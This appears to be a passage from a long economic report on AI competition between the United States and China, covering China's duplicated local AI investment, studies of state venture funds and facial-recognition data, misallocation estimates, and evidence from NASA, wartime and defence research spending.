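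American data centres need permits, grid connections and some local tolerance. Wang notes that many voters see their electricity bills rising and are uneasy about Silicon Valley's promises, and that Trump's dislike of wind turbines has held back one source of new power. Federal orders can shorten federal reviews, but they do not make projects popular locally.

Delay is expensive because chips age quickly. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that will be worth running for five years. If the grid connection comes a year late, the company loses a fifth of their useful life, or about $2 billion. But local opposition can reflect costs that the company does not pay, such as higher bills for households. Overriding such opposition would raise investment in AI by more than it raised national income.

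### Where researchers choose to work

A large share of AI researchers, including many at American laboratories, studied at Chinese universities. Those who stay in the United States may earn around ten times as much as they would in China, and they have more computing power and strong colleagues. Each good researcher who joins a laboratory makes it more appealing to the next. American laboratories also have higher revenue, which helps them pay for staff and chips.

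In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the country where researchers work keeps the benefits of their work that no employer pays them for, so the movement of researchers from China to the United States helps the United States at China's expense. In his letter, Wang doubts that this advantage will last. Researchers may tire of uncertain immigration rules, prefer life in Shanghai or miss their families, and investigations of US-based scientists may push others out. Early in the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, who then built missile systems for China.

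The Manus order suggests that Beijing wants to keep talent at home too. According to Crellin, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that China sees AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". But the order blocked the sale of a company, which is different from stopping a researcher from taking a job in California.

Much of the evidence on talent comes from researchers' CVs and occasional disclosures by American laboratories. These sources provide much more information about people who moved to the United States than about those who stayed in China or returned there.

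### How officials' careers lead cities into the same fields

Leia Wang's interviews with Chinese investors help to explain why many local governments back the same industries. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **Beijing names a field.** In November 2023, for example, the industry ministry described humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology.
2. **Local governments adjust their plans and funds to match.** Officials need measurable progress before their next posting, within three to five years, so they favour companies that can open a factory or launch a product soon.
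3. **Cities attach reinvestment rules.** A company that takes a city's money must invest there, because a factory elsewhere does nothing for the official's record, even if it would be cheaper to run.
4. **Private investors and founders follow.** State money makes it easier to raise more money in a favoured field, while redemption clauses push companies towards quick results.
5. **Companies in different cities end up making similar products.** More than 150 manufacturers entered the humanoid robot market within two years.

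If three cities could each pay for a factory making 3,000 robots a year, but one factory making 9,000 would cost a third less per robot, a national investor would build the large factory. Each mayor, however, is choosing between a small factory at home and no factory, so the country gets three small ones. That choice makes sense for each mayor's career, but the robots cost 50% more than they would from the large factory.

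Cities that used to specialise have become more alike as AI money draws them into the same few fields. Shenzhen was known for electronics, Hangzhou for internet platforms, and Hefei for display panels and electric cars. The money can arrive quickly. The robot maker Unitree had been fairly obscure for several years when the ministry's guidelines came out. It soon raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors, and it has since sought a stock-market value of 42 billion yuan ($6.2 billion).

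Chinese provinces sometimes act on AI before Beijing does. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count of 20 AI plans that 14 provinces announced in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan of 2017. The count may be too broad, since Zeng's example from Guangdong is a plan for "intelligent manufacturing". After 2017, some provinces relabelled existing plans as responses to Beijing to win its support. Zeng concludes that local officials and companies were competing for money and growth, with little thought for geopolitics.

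If Zeng is right, much of China's duplicated investment would have happened without the American rivalry. But the argument fits 2017 better than 2026, because the United States has since restricted chip exports, and Beijing set up its national AI fund within days of one round of restrictions. Rivalry now has more influence on Beijing's demands, though local officials' careers still shape what cities build.

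### The hundred model war

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush in China known as the "hundred model war". By mid-2023, Chinese companies had released at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total. Many were nearly identical. Companies then cut the prices they charged developers by more than 90%, and some later moved into other businesses, raised money at lower valuations or closed. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered over two years, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many existed and how many were ever active.

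Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the episode "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power", and President Xi asked for an end to "disorderly" price competition. The idle data centres support their view. When a centre runs at 25% of capacity, its building and machines cost four times as much per unit of computing as they would at full capacity. The centres were idle even though China was short of advanced chips, which suggests that much of the hardware was in the wrong place or of the wrong kind.

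One argument for rapid learning is that a price war can help the businesses that use AI even if it ruins investors. According to Leia Wang, usage on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in the first half of 2025. That was nearly five times the total for all of 2024, or almost ten times the previous year's rate. If prices had fallen to a tenth of their earlier level, sellers would have earned about the same as before while their customers got ten times as much. The real figures will differ because the price cuts came at different times and newer reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.

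Prices fell partly because of overcrowding and partly because Chinese laboratories learned to run models on less hardware. One method, called quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba used it to halve the memory its models needed, according to Chan's Brookings article. Chip shortages would have encouraged this work even with far fewer competitors.

Both readings can be true of the same episode. The first 10 or 20 companies probably learned a lot from one another and forced prices down. The hundredth company making nearly the same product is unlikely to have added much, though its engineers gained experience they could take to a stronger company. A single episode cannot show how many entrants China needed to get most of the benefit.

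Beijing has tried to limit the waste through industry pledges, mergers and a draft law against selling below cost. Leia Wang reports few results so far, and many observers doubt that the government will push hard, because low prices also help it spread AI through the economy.

### The comparison with electric vehicles

Leia Wang compares AI with electric cars. About 500 Chinese electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and easy local licences. Roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors had learned to produce very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. On this view, the AI companies failing today are a necessary loss in developing future exporters.

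BYD is a weak example of that process because it was making cars long before 2015, though the rush may have given it better suppliers and tougher competitors. Similarly, Alibaba and Tencent were already very large companies before the hundred model war. Moonshot AI is a better example of a successful newcomer.

China's electric car and AI industries also differ in ways that matter for growth. Making more cars brings down the cost of batteries and parts, whereas anyone can copy a finished open-weight model for almost nothing, so AI gains less from having dozens of producers. BYD is paid for every car it exports, but many foreign users of Chinese AI models pay nothing to the companies that made them. China could also make the main parts of an electric car itself, while its AI laboratories depend on foreign chips that China cannot yet match.

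Robots and driverless cars fit the comparison better, because they share many suppliers with electric cars and companies sell them by the unit or the ride. WeRide, a Guangzhou company, has permits for driverless taxis in eight countries and runs more than 100 in the Middle East. Foreign governments can block these products with tariffs or safety rules more easily than they can stop people from downloading an AI model.

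Choosing electric cars as the precedent also makes Chinese industrial policy look better than a wider selection would. Dan Wang writes in his letter that China is still well behind in semiconductors and aviation, even though the state has supported chips through the Big Fund since 2014. A fair test would list every industry that Beijing favoured at a given date and see how each turned out, because starting with today's winners leaves out the industries that received similar help and never became competitive.

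### American startups and dependence on a few companies

American universities supply the technology industry with research and founders. Google, for example, grew out of a research project at Stanford. Dan Wang describes Silicon Valley as unusually open to immigrants and young people. The typical founder in a recent group at Y Combinator, a programme that funds new startups, was 24 years old, compared with 30 three years earlier. Wang also says that founders there readily help one another. This spreads knowledge between companies, one of the spillovers that make research valuable to the wider economy.

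Investors with plenty of money can back a company before it has proved itself. Benchmark invested in Manus within about two months of the product's release. Foreign funds once brought a similar high-risk approach to China, as Leia Wang notes, but redemption clauses now make ambitious projects more dangerous for founders there.

Silicon Valley also has herding. Dan Wang writes that its startups and investors chase one big technology at a time and do not welcome dissent. No official's promotion depends on these choices, so China's system for promoting officials can't be the only cause of herding.

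American AI spending is also concentrated among a few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Chan's Brookings article. Chan worries that data centres could crowd out other AI research and business activity, raise energy prices and hide weakness elsewhere in the economy. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, has called the American economy "increasingly a highly leveraged bet on deep learning", the method behind current AI models.

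Large companies can pay for projects that no startup could afford, and they avoid some of the duplication in the Chinese case. But if all four companies have misjudged the demand for computing, they will all lose money at the same time. China's many companies would have reduced that risk somewhat if they had tried different things, but most of them built the same kind of model.

### Competition as a reason for lighter regulation

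Many American officials and companies argue that the United States should not adopt strict AI rules while it competes with China. They reason that the first country to develop very capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, that rules slow developers down and that China won't wait. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban did not become law. The head of Scale AI had already bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer.

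Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it.

Abiri argues that permanent cuts in oversight would bring only a temporary advantage, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good reply to claims of lasting dominance, but it is weaker as a commercial argument, because American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones despite leading by only months.

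Abiri questions whether rules slow innovation a great deal, arguing that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Most of this evidence comes from environmental regulation. Emission limits pushed carmakers towards a new product they could sell, and it is not obvious that AI safety tests would do the same for AI companies.

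Abiri thinks deregulating AI to move faster would make a country less safe, because it would spread tools for disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make advanced AI harder to control. These are mainly security risks, but a serious accident could also reduce growth if it led businesses to stop using AI or governments to ban it suddenly.

The argument for lighter regulation also groups very different rules together. Wang's case for a more engineering-minded America supports faster approval of power lines and data centres, where delay leaves expensive equipment idle, but it does not imply weaker safety tests for models. If a test delayed every American release by one month and Chinese developers faced no delay, a seven-month lead would shrink to six months. The pace of improvement would stay the same unless the test also kept researchers from using each model to build the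 next one.

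## Statistical studies of Chinese state support

Economists have matched Chinese state support to records of firms, investments and patents to estimate its effects. Most studies of supported firms find gains, such as more software or better patents. Studies of whole industries and of the entire economy mostly find that the support misallocated labour and capital. Only two studies deal with AI firms, and neither measures how productive those firms became.

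### AI firms backed by state funds

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced money from 1,863 Chinese government funds to 45,419 firms. The funds had put 73% of their money into other funds, some of which invested in further funds. The researchers used ownership records to follow each investment through up to four layers, stopping when they reached a firm that makes goods or services. This accounted for more than 90% of the money.

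The researchers counted a firm as an AI firm if its registered description contained a term such as "machine learning", "big data" or "automation". About 1.4 million firms qualified, though many of them probably do little that an engineer would call AI. State funds had backed 9,623 of the qualifying firms by 2023.

Beraja and colleagues judged these firms by how many software products they had made. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software as state-backed firms. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500%, more than the privately backed firms did. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, notes that the privately backed firms still produced more in total.

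A low starting point makes a high growth rate easier to reach. For example, if a state-backed firm goes from two products to 12 while a privately backed firm goes from six to 30, the state-backed firm has the higher growth rate (500% compared with 400%) but has added fewer products (ten compared with 24).

The faster growth may also reflect which firms the state funds picked. In a summary of their results, Beraja and colleagues say they controlled for each firm's age, location, founding year and earlier software output. But they were still comparing different firms, and fund managers meet founders and see contracts and prototypes that a software count does not capture. The managers may therefore have picked firms that would have grown quickly without state money.

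One of Beraja and colleagues' own results suggests that this happened. Firms backed by a state fund from their home region had similar software records to firms backed by one from elsewhere, but later produced significantly more software. Beraja and colleagues think local funds know things about local firms that the records omit. The better the funds are at picking firms, the less of the firms' later growth can be credited to the funding.

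Picking good firms would still be useful if those firms could not have raised money elsewhere. That is plausible in poorer inland provinces, where state funds are common and private funds are scarce, but less so in Beijing or Shanghai.

Software counts are also a poor guide to productivity. A firm that goes from one product to six while its staff grows from 10 to 60 is no more productive. A count gives a minor tool the same weight as a product with millions of users and ignores prices, sales and equipment. State funds invested an average of about $19 million in each AI firm they backed. Almost any firm could write more software with that much money, so Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the extra software was worth the cost.

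### Whether private investors follow the state

Both state and private funds backed 4,115 of the AI firms, and the state invested first in about 71% of these. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as crowding in, where state investment attracts private investment. Private investors often can't tell which firms Chinese policy will favour, so a state fund's choice gives them useful information. They were more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund. The difference was larger for firms that had produced little software, where investors had less other information.

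The fact that a state fund invested before private investors does not prove that its decision caused theirs. Both may have noticed the same promising firm, with the state fund moving faster or accepting more risk. They may also have planned to invest together from the start.

The 71% also excludes the 5,508 firms that received state money but no private investment. With these included, the state backed about 8,400 firms before any private investor did, and private funds had followed into roughly 2,900 of them (about 35%) by 2023. Some of the others had received state money only recently and may attract private investors later. Only about a fifth of the state funds' AI deals were direct choices, which private investors seem to value most.

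### The 2014 Budget Law

A change in the law offers a better way to separate the effect of state funds from the effect of how the state selects firms. In August 2014 China's legislature amended the Budget Law to limit local debt and make local spending more transparent. In December the State Council barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so many turned from subsidies to investment funds. Wuhan's government, for example, announced in 2015 that money for industrial development should go into equity investments instead of subsidies.

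In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) used an event study to compare cities more and less exposed to this change, before and after it happened. They assumed that the reform hit a city harder if it had paid larger subsidies, relative to its GDP, from 2011 to 2013. Their data covered 2009 to 2021 and included 415,662 venture deals, of which state investors made 107,109. Before 2014, state venture investment had followed similar trends in cities with high and low subsidies.

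Cheng and colleagues report their estimates per 1% difference in earlier subsidies. The table converts these to compare two otherwise similar cities, one of which had subsidised firms at twice the rate of the other.

| Outcome after the reform | Difference in the high-subsidy city | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| State venture deals | +30% | Strong |
| Private venture deals | +28% | Strong |
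| New firms | −5% | Strong |
| Registered capital of new firms | +4% | Weak |
| Patent applications | +4% | No clear effect |
| Patents granted | +18% | Disappears after allowing for provincial trends |
| Patents weighted by citations | +56% | Holds after allowing for provincial trends |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that state funds are more selective than subsidy offices, so fewer weak firms enter and the remaining research is better. The citation result supports this more than the number of patents granted, because provinces with high subsidies may have won more patents anyway. But citations are concentrated in very few cities. The average city had 59 in a year and the highest figure was 17,782, so a few technology centres could account for much of the estimate. Registered capital is a weak measure of quality because it shows how much money owners commit to a firm rather than how well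 the firm performs.

The reform also combined two changes, cuts to city subsidies and an expansion of city funds, and either could explain the results. Founders who would have opened a firm to collect a subsidy had less reason to do so after 2014, even in cities with no state fund. The fall in new firms may therefore be due more to the subsidy cuts than to venture capital. The estimates are best understood as the effect of replacing subsidies with state venture capital.

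The evidence that state funds draw in private investment is clearer. Private investors made more deals, both alongside state funds and without them. The effect was larger in cities where private investors were already active or had often invested jointly with state funds. In other cities, the estimated effect was about 5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. State funds may therefore be least effective at attracting private investment in cities that have little of it.

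Even a clear effect on cities does not show that private investment rose in China as a whole. If a venture firm moves a deal from Chengdu to Wuhan because Wuhan has a generous state fund, the comparison between cities shows crowding in, but the number of deals in the country is unchanged. The results also cover all industries, not just AI. The subsidy measure comes from a survey of industrial firms with sales above 20 million yuan, which probably misses most of the support that went to software companies.

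### Whether state funds prefer weak or mature firms

Beraja and colleagues found that state funds back AI firms with weaker records. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the funds prefer older firms with more registered capital, which sound like safer choices.

The findings are compatible because a firm can be old, well capitalised and bad at software. For example, a nine-year-old machinery maker that has just begun to develop robots might have a factory and plenty of capital but only one software product. A two-year-old startup with six software products and little capital would look stronger than the machinery maker in Beraja and colleagues' data but riskier in Cheng and colleagues' data. State funds also favour manufacturing, where firms like the machinery maker are common, and Cheng and colleagues study all industries, not only AI.

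The two studies still suggest different reasons for the funds' choices. If state funds mostly find obscure firms that private investors have missed, their choices give the market valuable information. If they mostly want to avoid losses and show quick results, they are likely to choose firms that could have borrowed from a bank. Comparing age, capital and software output within the same set of AI firms would help settle which is more common.

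### Fund managers' view of state investors

Fund managers may put private money into startups that the state has backed, yet avoid the state as an investor in their own funds. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested this in a 2019 field experiment. They worked with the Chinese data company Zero2IPO and received answers from 688 firms that manage venture capital and private equity funds. These firms raise money from outside investors and choose which companies to invest it in.

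Each manager rated 20 invented profiles of outside investors. Colonnelli and colleagues randomly varied features such as the investor's size, headquarters and ties to the government, so they could measure the effect of each feature separately. The managers had good reason to be honest because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* estimates that the average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid investors with government ties. The best-performing private managers and those who focused on new technology industries disliked such investors most, while managers at firms partly owned by the state did not mind them. In later surveys, managers complained mostly of political interference in their investment decisions.

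Managers disliked central agencies most and were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can speed up permits and grant tax relief. Since local governments run many of the guidance funds, the average result may overstate managers' dislike of those funds. That dislike could be a bigger obstacle for China's new national venture fund. However, private capital was much easier to find in 2019 than it is now, and managers with no other offers may accept money from investors they dislike.

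Colonnelli and colleagues also found that fund managers with some state ownership earned lower returns, about 23% a year compared with 31% for fully private ones. The gap remained after controlling for the managers' size and location. State investors put a disproportionate share of their money with these managers. This is consistent with waste but does not prove it, because a fund could earn a low return on a project that benefits other firms. Many of the returns are also reported by the managers themselves and based on estimated values of companies they have yet to sell.

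The experiment studied fund managers, which the paper often calls "firms", so it provides no direct evidence about startups. A founder with no other offers might welcome a state investor that a successful fund manager would refuse.

### Police data and facial recognition

The state can also support AI firms by giving them data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies facial-recognition firms that win contracts from the Chinese police and other security agencies. A firm that processes surveillance video for the police can train its algorithms on that video, and may then use them in products for shops or offices. One contract from Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces.

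Researchers identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a security contract data-rich if, when the agency awarded it, the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median area. Then they compared how many commercial products firms released before and after their first security contract.

Suppose a typical firm releases three extra commercial products in the three years after winning a data-poor contract and five extra after winning a data-rich one. Any police contract may bring money, reputation or political connections, which could explain the three. The difference of two is the estimated effect of the data. The real estimate was also about two products over three years. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more government software, so their commercial products did not come at its expense.

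This design deals with selection better than the study of state funds does, because all the firms being compared won a security contract. The two groups released software at similar rates before winning their contracts. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman also tested whether more capital, better connections or access to larger markets from data-rich contracts explained the result, and found that they did not.

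The researchers again counted products because they could not observe profits. Firms with more software had higher market values, which suggests that the products had some value. A language-processing model sorted the products by intended customer and was right about 72% of the time in tests. The researchers set it to label a product commercial only when the description was clear, so the count probably misses some commercial products.

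The effect may be smaller for today's chatbots. Facial recognition needs huge numbers of images of the same faces, which police have but private companies mostly lack. Language models learn mainly from text, much of it public, so street video would help them little. Government health records or factory data might help with other kinds of AI.

Data has an economic advantage over cash or engineers because many firms can use it at once without using it up. But a police contract gives the data only to the winning firm, and product counts leave out the costs of surveillance. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) modelled this trade-off in an earlier version of the paper and concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI can raise growth while distorting innovation, drawing resources away from other uses and infringing civil liberties.

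### How economists infer misallocation

None of these studies shows whether labour and capital would have produced more in firms that the state did not support. Economists usually answer that question by comparing firms' revenue productivity, which is the value of a firm's output relative to the capital and labour it uses. Chen, Herrera and Lugauer (2022), in *Policy and Misallocation*, give the standard formula, which comes from Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow:

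revenue productivity = P × Y / (K^α × (wL)^(1−α))

Here P is the firm's price, Y is its output, K is capital, L is labour, w is the wage and α is capital's share.

In this theory, revenue productivity should be about the same for every firm in an industry if labour and capital can move freely. An efficient firm expands, lowering its price to sell the extra output, until another worker would bring in no more revenue there than at a rival. If large differences remain, something is probably keeping workers or capital in the wrong firms.

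Subsidies make firms larger than they should be, while barriers keep them too small. Suppose a worker costs 100 a day. If the state pays 20 of that, a firm will keep hiring until the last worker brings in only 80. Another firm that lacks a licence to expand might stop hiring when one more worker would bring in 125. Moving one worker from the subsidised firm to the restricted one would raise the value of output by 45 a day.

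Trade barriers have a similar effect to the missing licence. A firm without foreign competitors can charge more by producing less, so an extra worker would produce goods worth more than the wage. A subsidy could partly correct this by encouraging the firm to expand. Whether a subsidy adds to misallocation therefore depends on the other policies already affecting the industry.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to China's tenth Five-Year Plan (2001–2005). They compared industries that the plan newly supported with industries that neither it nor the previous plan supported. The two groups had followed similar trends before the plan. Afterwards, the variance of revenue productivity rose by about 0.03 more in the supported industries than in the others, or 6% of its level in 2000.

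In Hsieh and Klenow's model, under standard assumptions, an increase in this variance lowers an industry's TFP by σ/2 times the increase, where σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. If σ is 3, a common choice, an increase of 0.03 lowers TFP in the supported industries by about 4.5% (1.5 × 0.03). The loss would be larger if customers switched more easily.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in supported industries, firms with low revenue productivity received larger subsidies, while firms with high revenue productivity paid relatively more tax. Average revenue productivity rose, but firms' physical output from given inputs did not, which suggests that the plan raised prices more than efficiency.

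The method can count other differences between firms as misallocation. Revenue productivity may differ because firms reported their capital inaccurately, or because one firm has just built a factory and is not yet using it fully. Comparing changes across industries removes some of these errors, but not those the plan itself caused, for example by prompting many firms to build factories at once. The data are also two decades old and cover manufacturing.

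### The cost to the whole economy

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated the cost of state support across the whole economy. It used listed companies' accounts and land records to value cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries. The total was about 4% of GDP a year.

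They then used a model to estimate how industrial policies relate to misallocation across a broad sample of firms. Subsidies tended to cause too much production, while trade and regulatory barriers held production down. Together, the policies lowered China's TFP by about 1.2%.

The 4% and the 1.2% measure different things, so one should not add them. Much of the 4% is a transfer from taxpayers, savers and local governments to favoured firms, while the 1.2% is output lost because labour and capital are misallocated.

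The TFP loss is also a one-time difference in level. Suppose Chinese TFP is 98.8 with the policies and would be 100 without them. If Beijing phased out the policies over ten years, TFP growth would be about 0.12 percentage points higher each year during that decade and then return to its earlier rate. A policy that permanently changed the pace of innovation could have a far larger effect.

The 1.2% figure includes only misallocation. This kind of calculation holds each firm's technology fixed, so it omits what firms learn by producing more and what other firms learn from them. A subsidy that made a battery maker too large in 2010 would count as a loss even if the experience made everyone's batteries cheaper by 2020. Industrial policy raised Chinese TFP overall only if learning and spillovers added more than 1.2%. Garcia-Macia and colleagues recommend that China scale back industrial policy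 and make it more transparent.

Their estimate also covers all industries and provides little information about AI in particular. If AI received 5% of the support, and that support distorted the economy in proportion, it would lower TFP by only 0.06%. The true share could be higher or lower. The four kinds of support they priced also exclude equity stakes, so the 4% probably leaves out most of what state investment funds have put into AI firms.

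### Gains at supported firms and a loss overall

State support can make a firm larger and more productive while making the country less productive. In a hypothetical example, two firms each employ 100 engineers. The state supports the less productive firm, which uses the money to hire 50 engineers from its rival. Learning from the extra work raises the supported firm's output per engineer by 5%, from 8 to 8.4.

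| | Output before | Output after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported firm | 100 × 8 = 800 | 150 × 8.4 = 1,260 |
| Other firm | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| Both firms | 1,800 | 1,760 |

The supported firm becomes more productive, and its output rises by 57.5%. But total output falls by about 2%, because half of the better firm's engineers now work where they produce less.

A study that compared the two firms would make the policy look even better. The supported firm grew by 57.5% and the other shrank by 50%, a gap of 107.5 percentage points. Almost half of that gap is harm the policy did to the comparison firm. The same problem can affect studies of cities or industries when support in one draws people and money out of another.

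The result depends on how much the supported firm learns. If its output per engineer had risen by 10% instead of 5%, total output would have been 1,820, a small gain for the country. The policy would also succeed if the other firm learned enough from its rival to make up the difference. The IMF estimate therefore cannot establish whether the policy succeeds, because it measures the loss from having engineers in the wrong firm but not what either firm learns.

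Shipbuilding is the Chinese industry where economists have come closest to measuring both the costs and the benefits of state support. China made it a strategic industry in 2006. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research methods, describes how Myrto Kalouptsidi estimated shipyards' costs before and after that date and then simulated the market without subsidies. In the simulation, the Chinese industry was half as large. The subsidies also made ships cheaper, but the gains were minor compared with the subsidies' cost of about $4 billion.

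*China's Industrial Policy*, a later study by Kalouptsidi, Barwick and Zahur that covers a wider range of policies, found the same pattern. State support greatly increased investment, the number of new shipyards and China's share of the world market. It also split production among too many yards and left more of them idle. The policy worked very well for the government's own aim of building the world's largest shipbuilding industry.

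Gains for supported firms are not certain either. In *The actual effect of China's "Made in China 2025" initiative*, Branstetter and Li argue that outsiders may have overestimated the effects of this plan to move Chinese industry into advanced products. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* reports that firms in cities that copied other cities' policies had lower productivity.

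State support for AI could have better or worse results than support for shipbuilding did. Advanced chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and spending cannot quickly increase the supply of either, so support for one Chinese laboratory probably takes a good deal of both from others. The many near-identical models of 2023 also resemble the surplus shipyards. But knowledge spreads much more easily in AI than in shipbuilding, because any company can build on an open-weight model.

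Those benefits also reach other countries, so a study limited to Chinese firms could understate the support's value to the world. Such a study could also overstate the support's value to China if it followed only the firms that received the money and ignored those that lost chips and engineers to them.

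## Studies of American public research spending and earlier rivalries

The United States has twice raised research spending sharply to beat a rival, first during the Second World War and again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Economists can follow the effects of both episodes over decades, which is not yet possible for AI. Their studies suggest that rivalry can lead a government to fund research that raises productivity, but also that a country can win a race without becoming more productive.

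### The race to the Moon

Congress created the space agency NASA in 1958, and in 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade. In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of federal spending. At the peak, more than 400,000 people worked on the programme, about 90% of them for private contractors.

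Comparing places that won NASA contracts with places that did not would be misleading, because NASA looked for the most capable firms, and those might have grown quickly anyway. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, dealt with this problem by using American intelligence on the Soviet space programme. A 2023 working paper by Kantor and Whalley sets out the method:

1. They used the CIA's declassified reports on Soviet space capabilities as a list of the technologies that spaceflight required. Soviet engineers had no reason to favour technologies in which American firms were strong, since the two countries barely traded or shared research.
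2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for similar wording, to find which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies.
3. They compared growth after 1958 in the more and less capable places, looking at transport equipment and electronics, the two industries that received 89% of NASA's contractor spending.
4. They subtracted the same gap for industries that NASA hardly used, to remove anything else that made the capable places grow faster.

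Suppose aircraft output grew by 60% in capable counties and 25% in others, a gap of 35 percentage points, while furniture output grew by 20% and 15%, a gap of 5 points. The furniture gap suggests that 5 of the 35 points would have appeared without NASA, so the estimated effect is 30 points.

Kantor and Whalley's data covered 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before the space race, the more and less capable places had followed similar trends. Afterwards, employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% relative to the others, as Kantor explained in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with both economists. Productivity did not rise measurably, and the firms produced more because they had more workers and equipment. The economists found no spillovers to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring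 counties.

Kantor's university, Florida State University (2026), reports that each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for ordinary government spending. The 2023 version of Kantor's study estimated $1.60. It also used the same output estimates to calculate a 77% annual return, so an updated estimate of the return would probably be lower too. In both versions, productivity did not improve.

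Kantor's explanation is that NASA mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much fundamental knowledge. But a comparison between counties can't detect a benefit that reaches every county equally. The space programme helped advance integrated circuits and digital communications, for example. If better circuits raised productivity by 1% everywhere, the gap between counties would stay the same. Kantor and Whalley cite Myers and Lanahan, who studied Energy Department grants and found that just under half of all spillovers were local. The NASA estimates also leave out research at universities and the agency's own centres, which may have produced more basic knowledge than the contractors did.

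### Wartime and defence research

The Second World War is a more encouraging precedent. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a wartime agency, paid companies and universities to develop military technologies and medical treatments. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat explain that the atomic bomb was one of dozens of programmes OSRD started, and that the agency's work also transformed civilian life.

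In a separate paper, *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat compared patenting before and after the war in places and technologies that received more of the wartime research with patenting in those that received less. They found that the contracts helped technology clusters grow long after the agency had closed. Comparing each cluster with its own pre-war patenting removes any advantage that stayed constant, and the agency chose contractors to win the war, not to develop postwar industry. But capable places won more of the work, and some of them might have pulled ahead anyway. If inventors moved to the growing clusters, more patents there may also mean fewer elsewhere.

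OSRD worked on many problems at once, and several of its solutions had large civilian markets, whereas NASA's contractors built equipment for one customer and one mission. That difference could explain much of the contrast, though Gross and Sampat caution against applying the wartime model too widely.

Later defence research has increased private research spending. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries in rich countries and individual firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already doing well, so a correlation between public and private research spending does not show which causes the other. Moretti and colleagues therefore used only the part of public funding that they could predict from changes in defence research.

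Suppose aerospace normally receives 20% of a country's defence research money and textiles receive 1%. If a new military threat leads the government to spend 100 more on defence research, the predicted increase is 20 for aerospace and 1 for textiles, whatever the commercial prospects of either industry. If private research repeatedly rises more in the industries with larger predicted increases, public money is probably the cause. The main weakness of this inference is that a threat also brings orders for aircraft, which could encourage private research even without the public research money.

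In the 2019 version, Moretti and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and firms were already spending. If each spends $50, an extra $5 of public money brings in about $2.50 to $3 of private money. If the government spends $10 and firms spend $90, an extra $1 of public money brings in about $4.50 to $5.40.

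Moretti and colleagues also found that the additional private research raised productivity, and that public funding in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. Their productivity result conflicts with that of the space-race study, but they measured the effect of research that firms chose to pay for themselves. Firms presumably chose projects they expected to profit from, whereas NASA contractors built what NASA ordered.

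### Civilian research and national productivity

Studies of single programmes miss benefits that spread across the whole country. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for effects on TFP in the entire American business sector.

They collected data on the research funding that Congress gave five agencies from 1947 to 2019, including the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Then they read budget papers, speeches and committee reports to learn why Congress had made each of 257 large changes in funding. They excluded 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, because a recession can affect both research budgets and later productivity. Several of the remaining changes were responses to rivalry with the Soviet Union, including the creation of NASA and spending to close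 a supposed missile gap.

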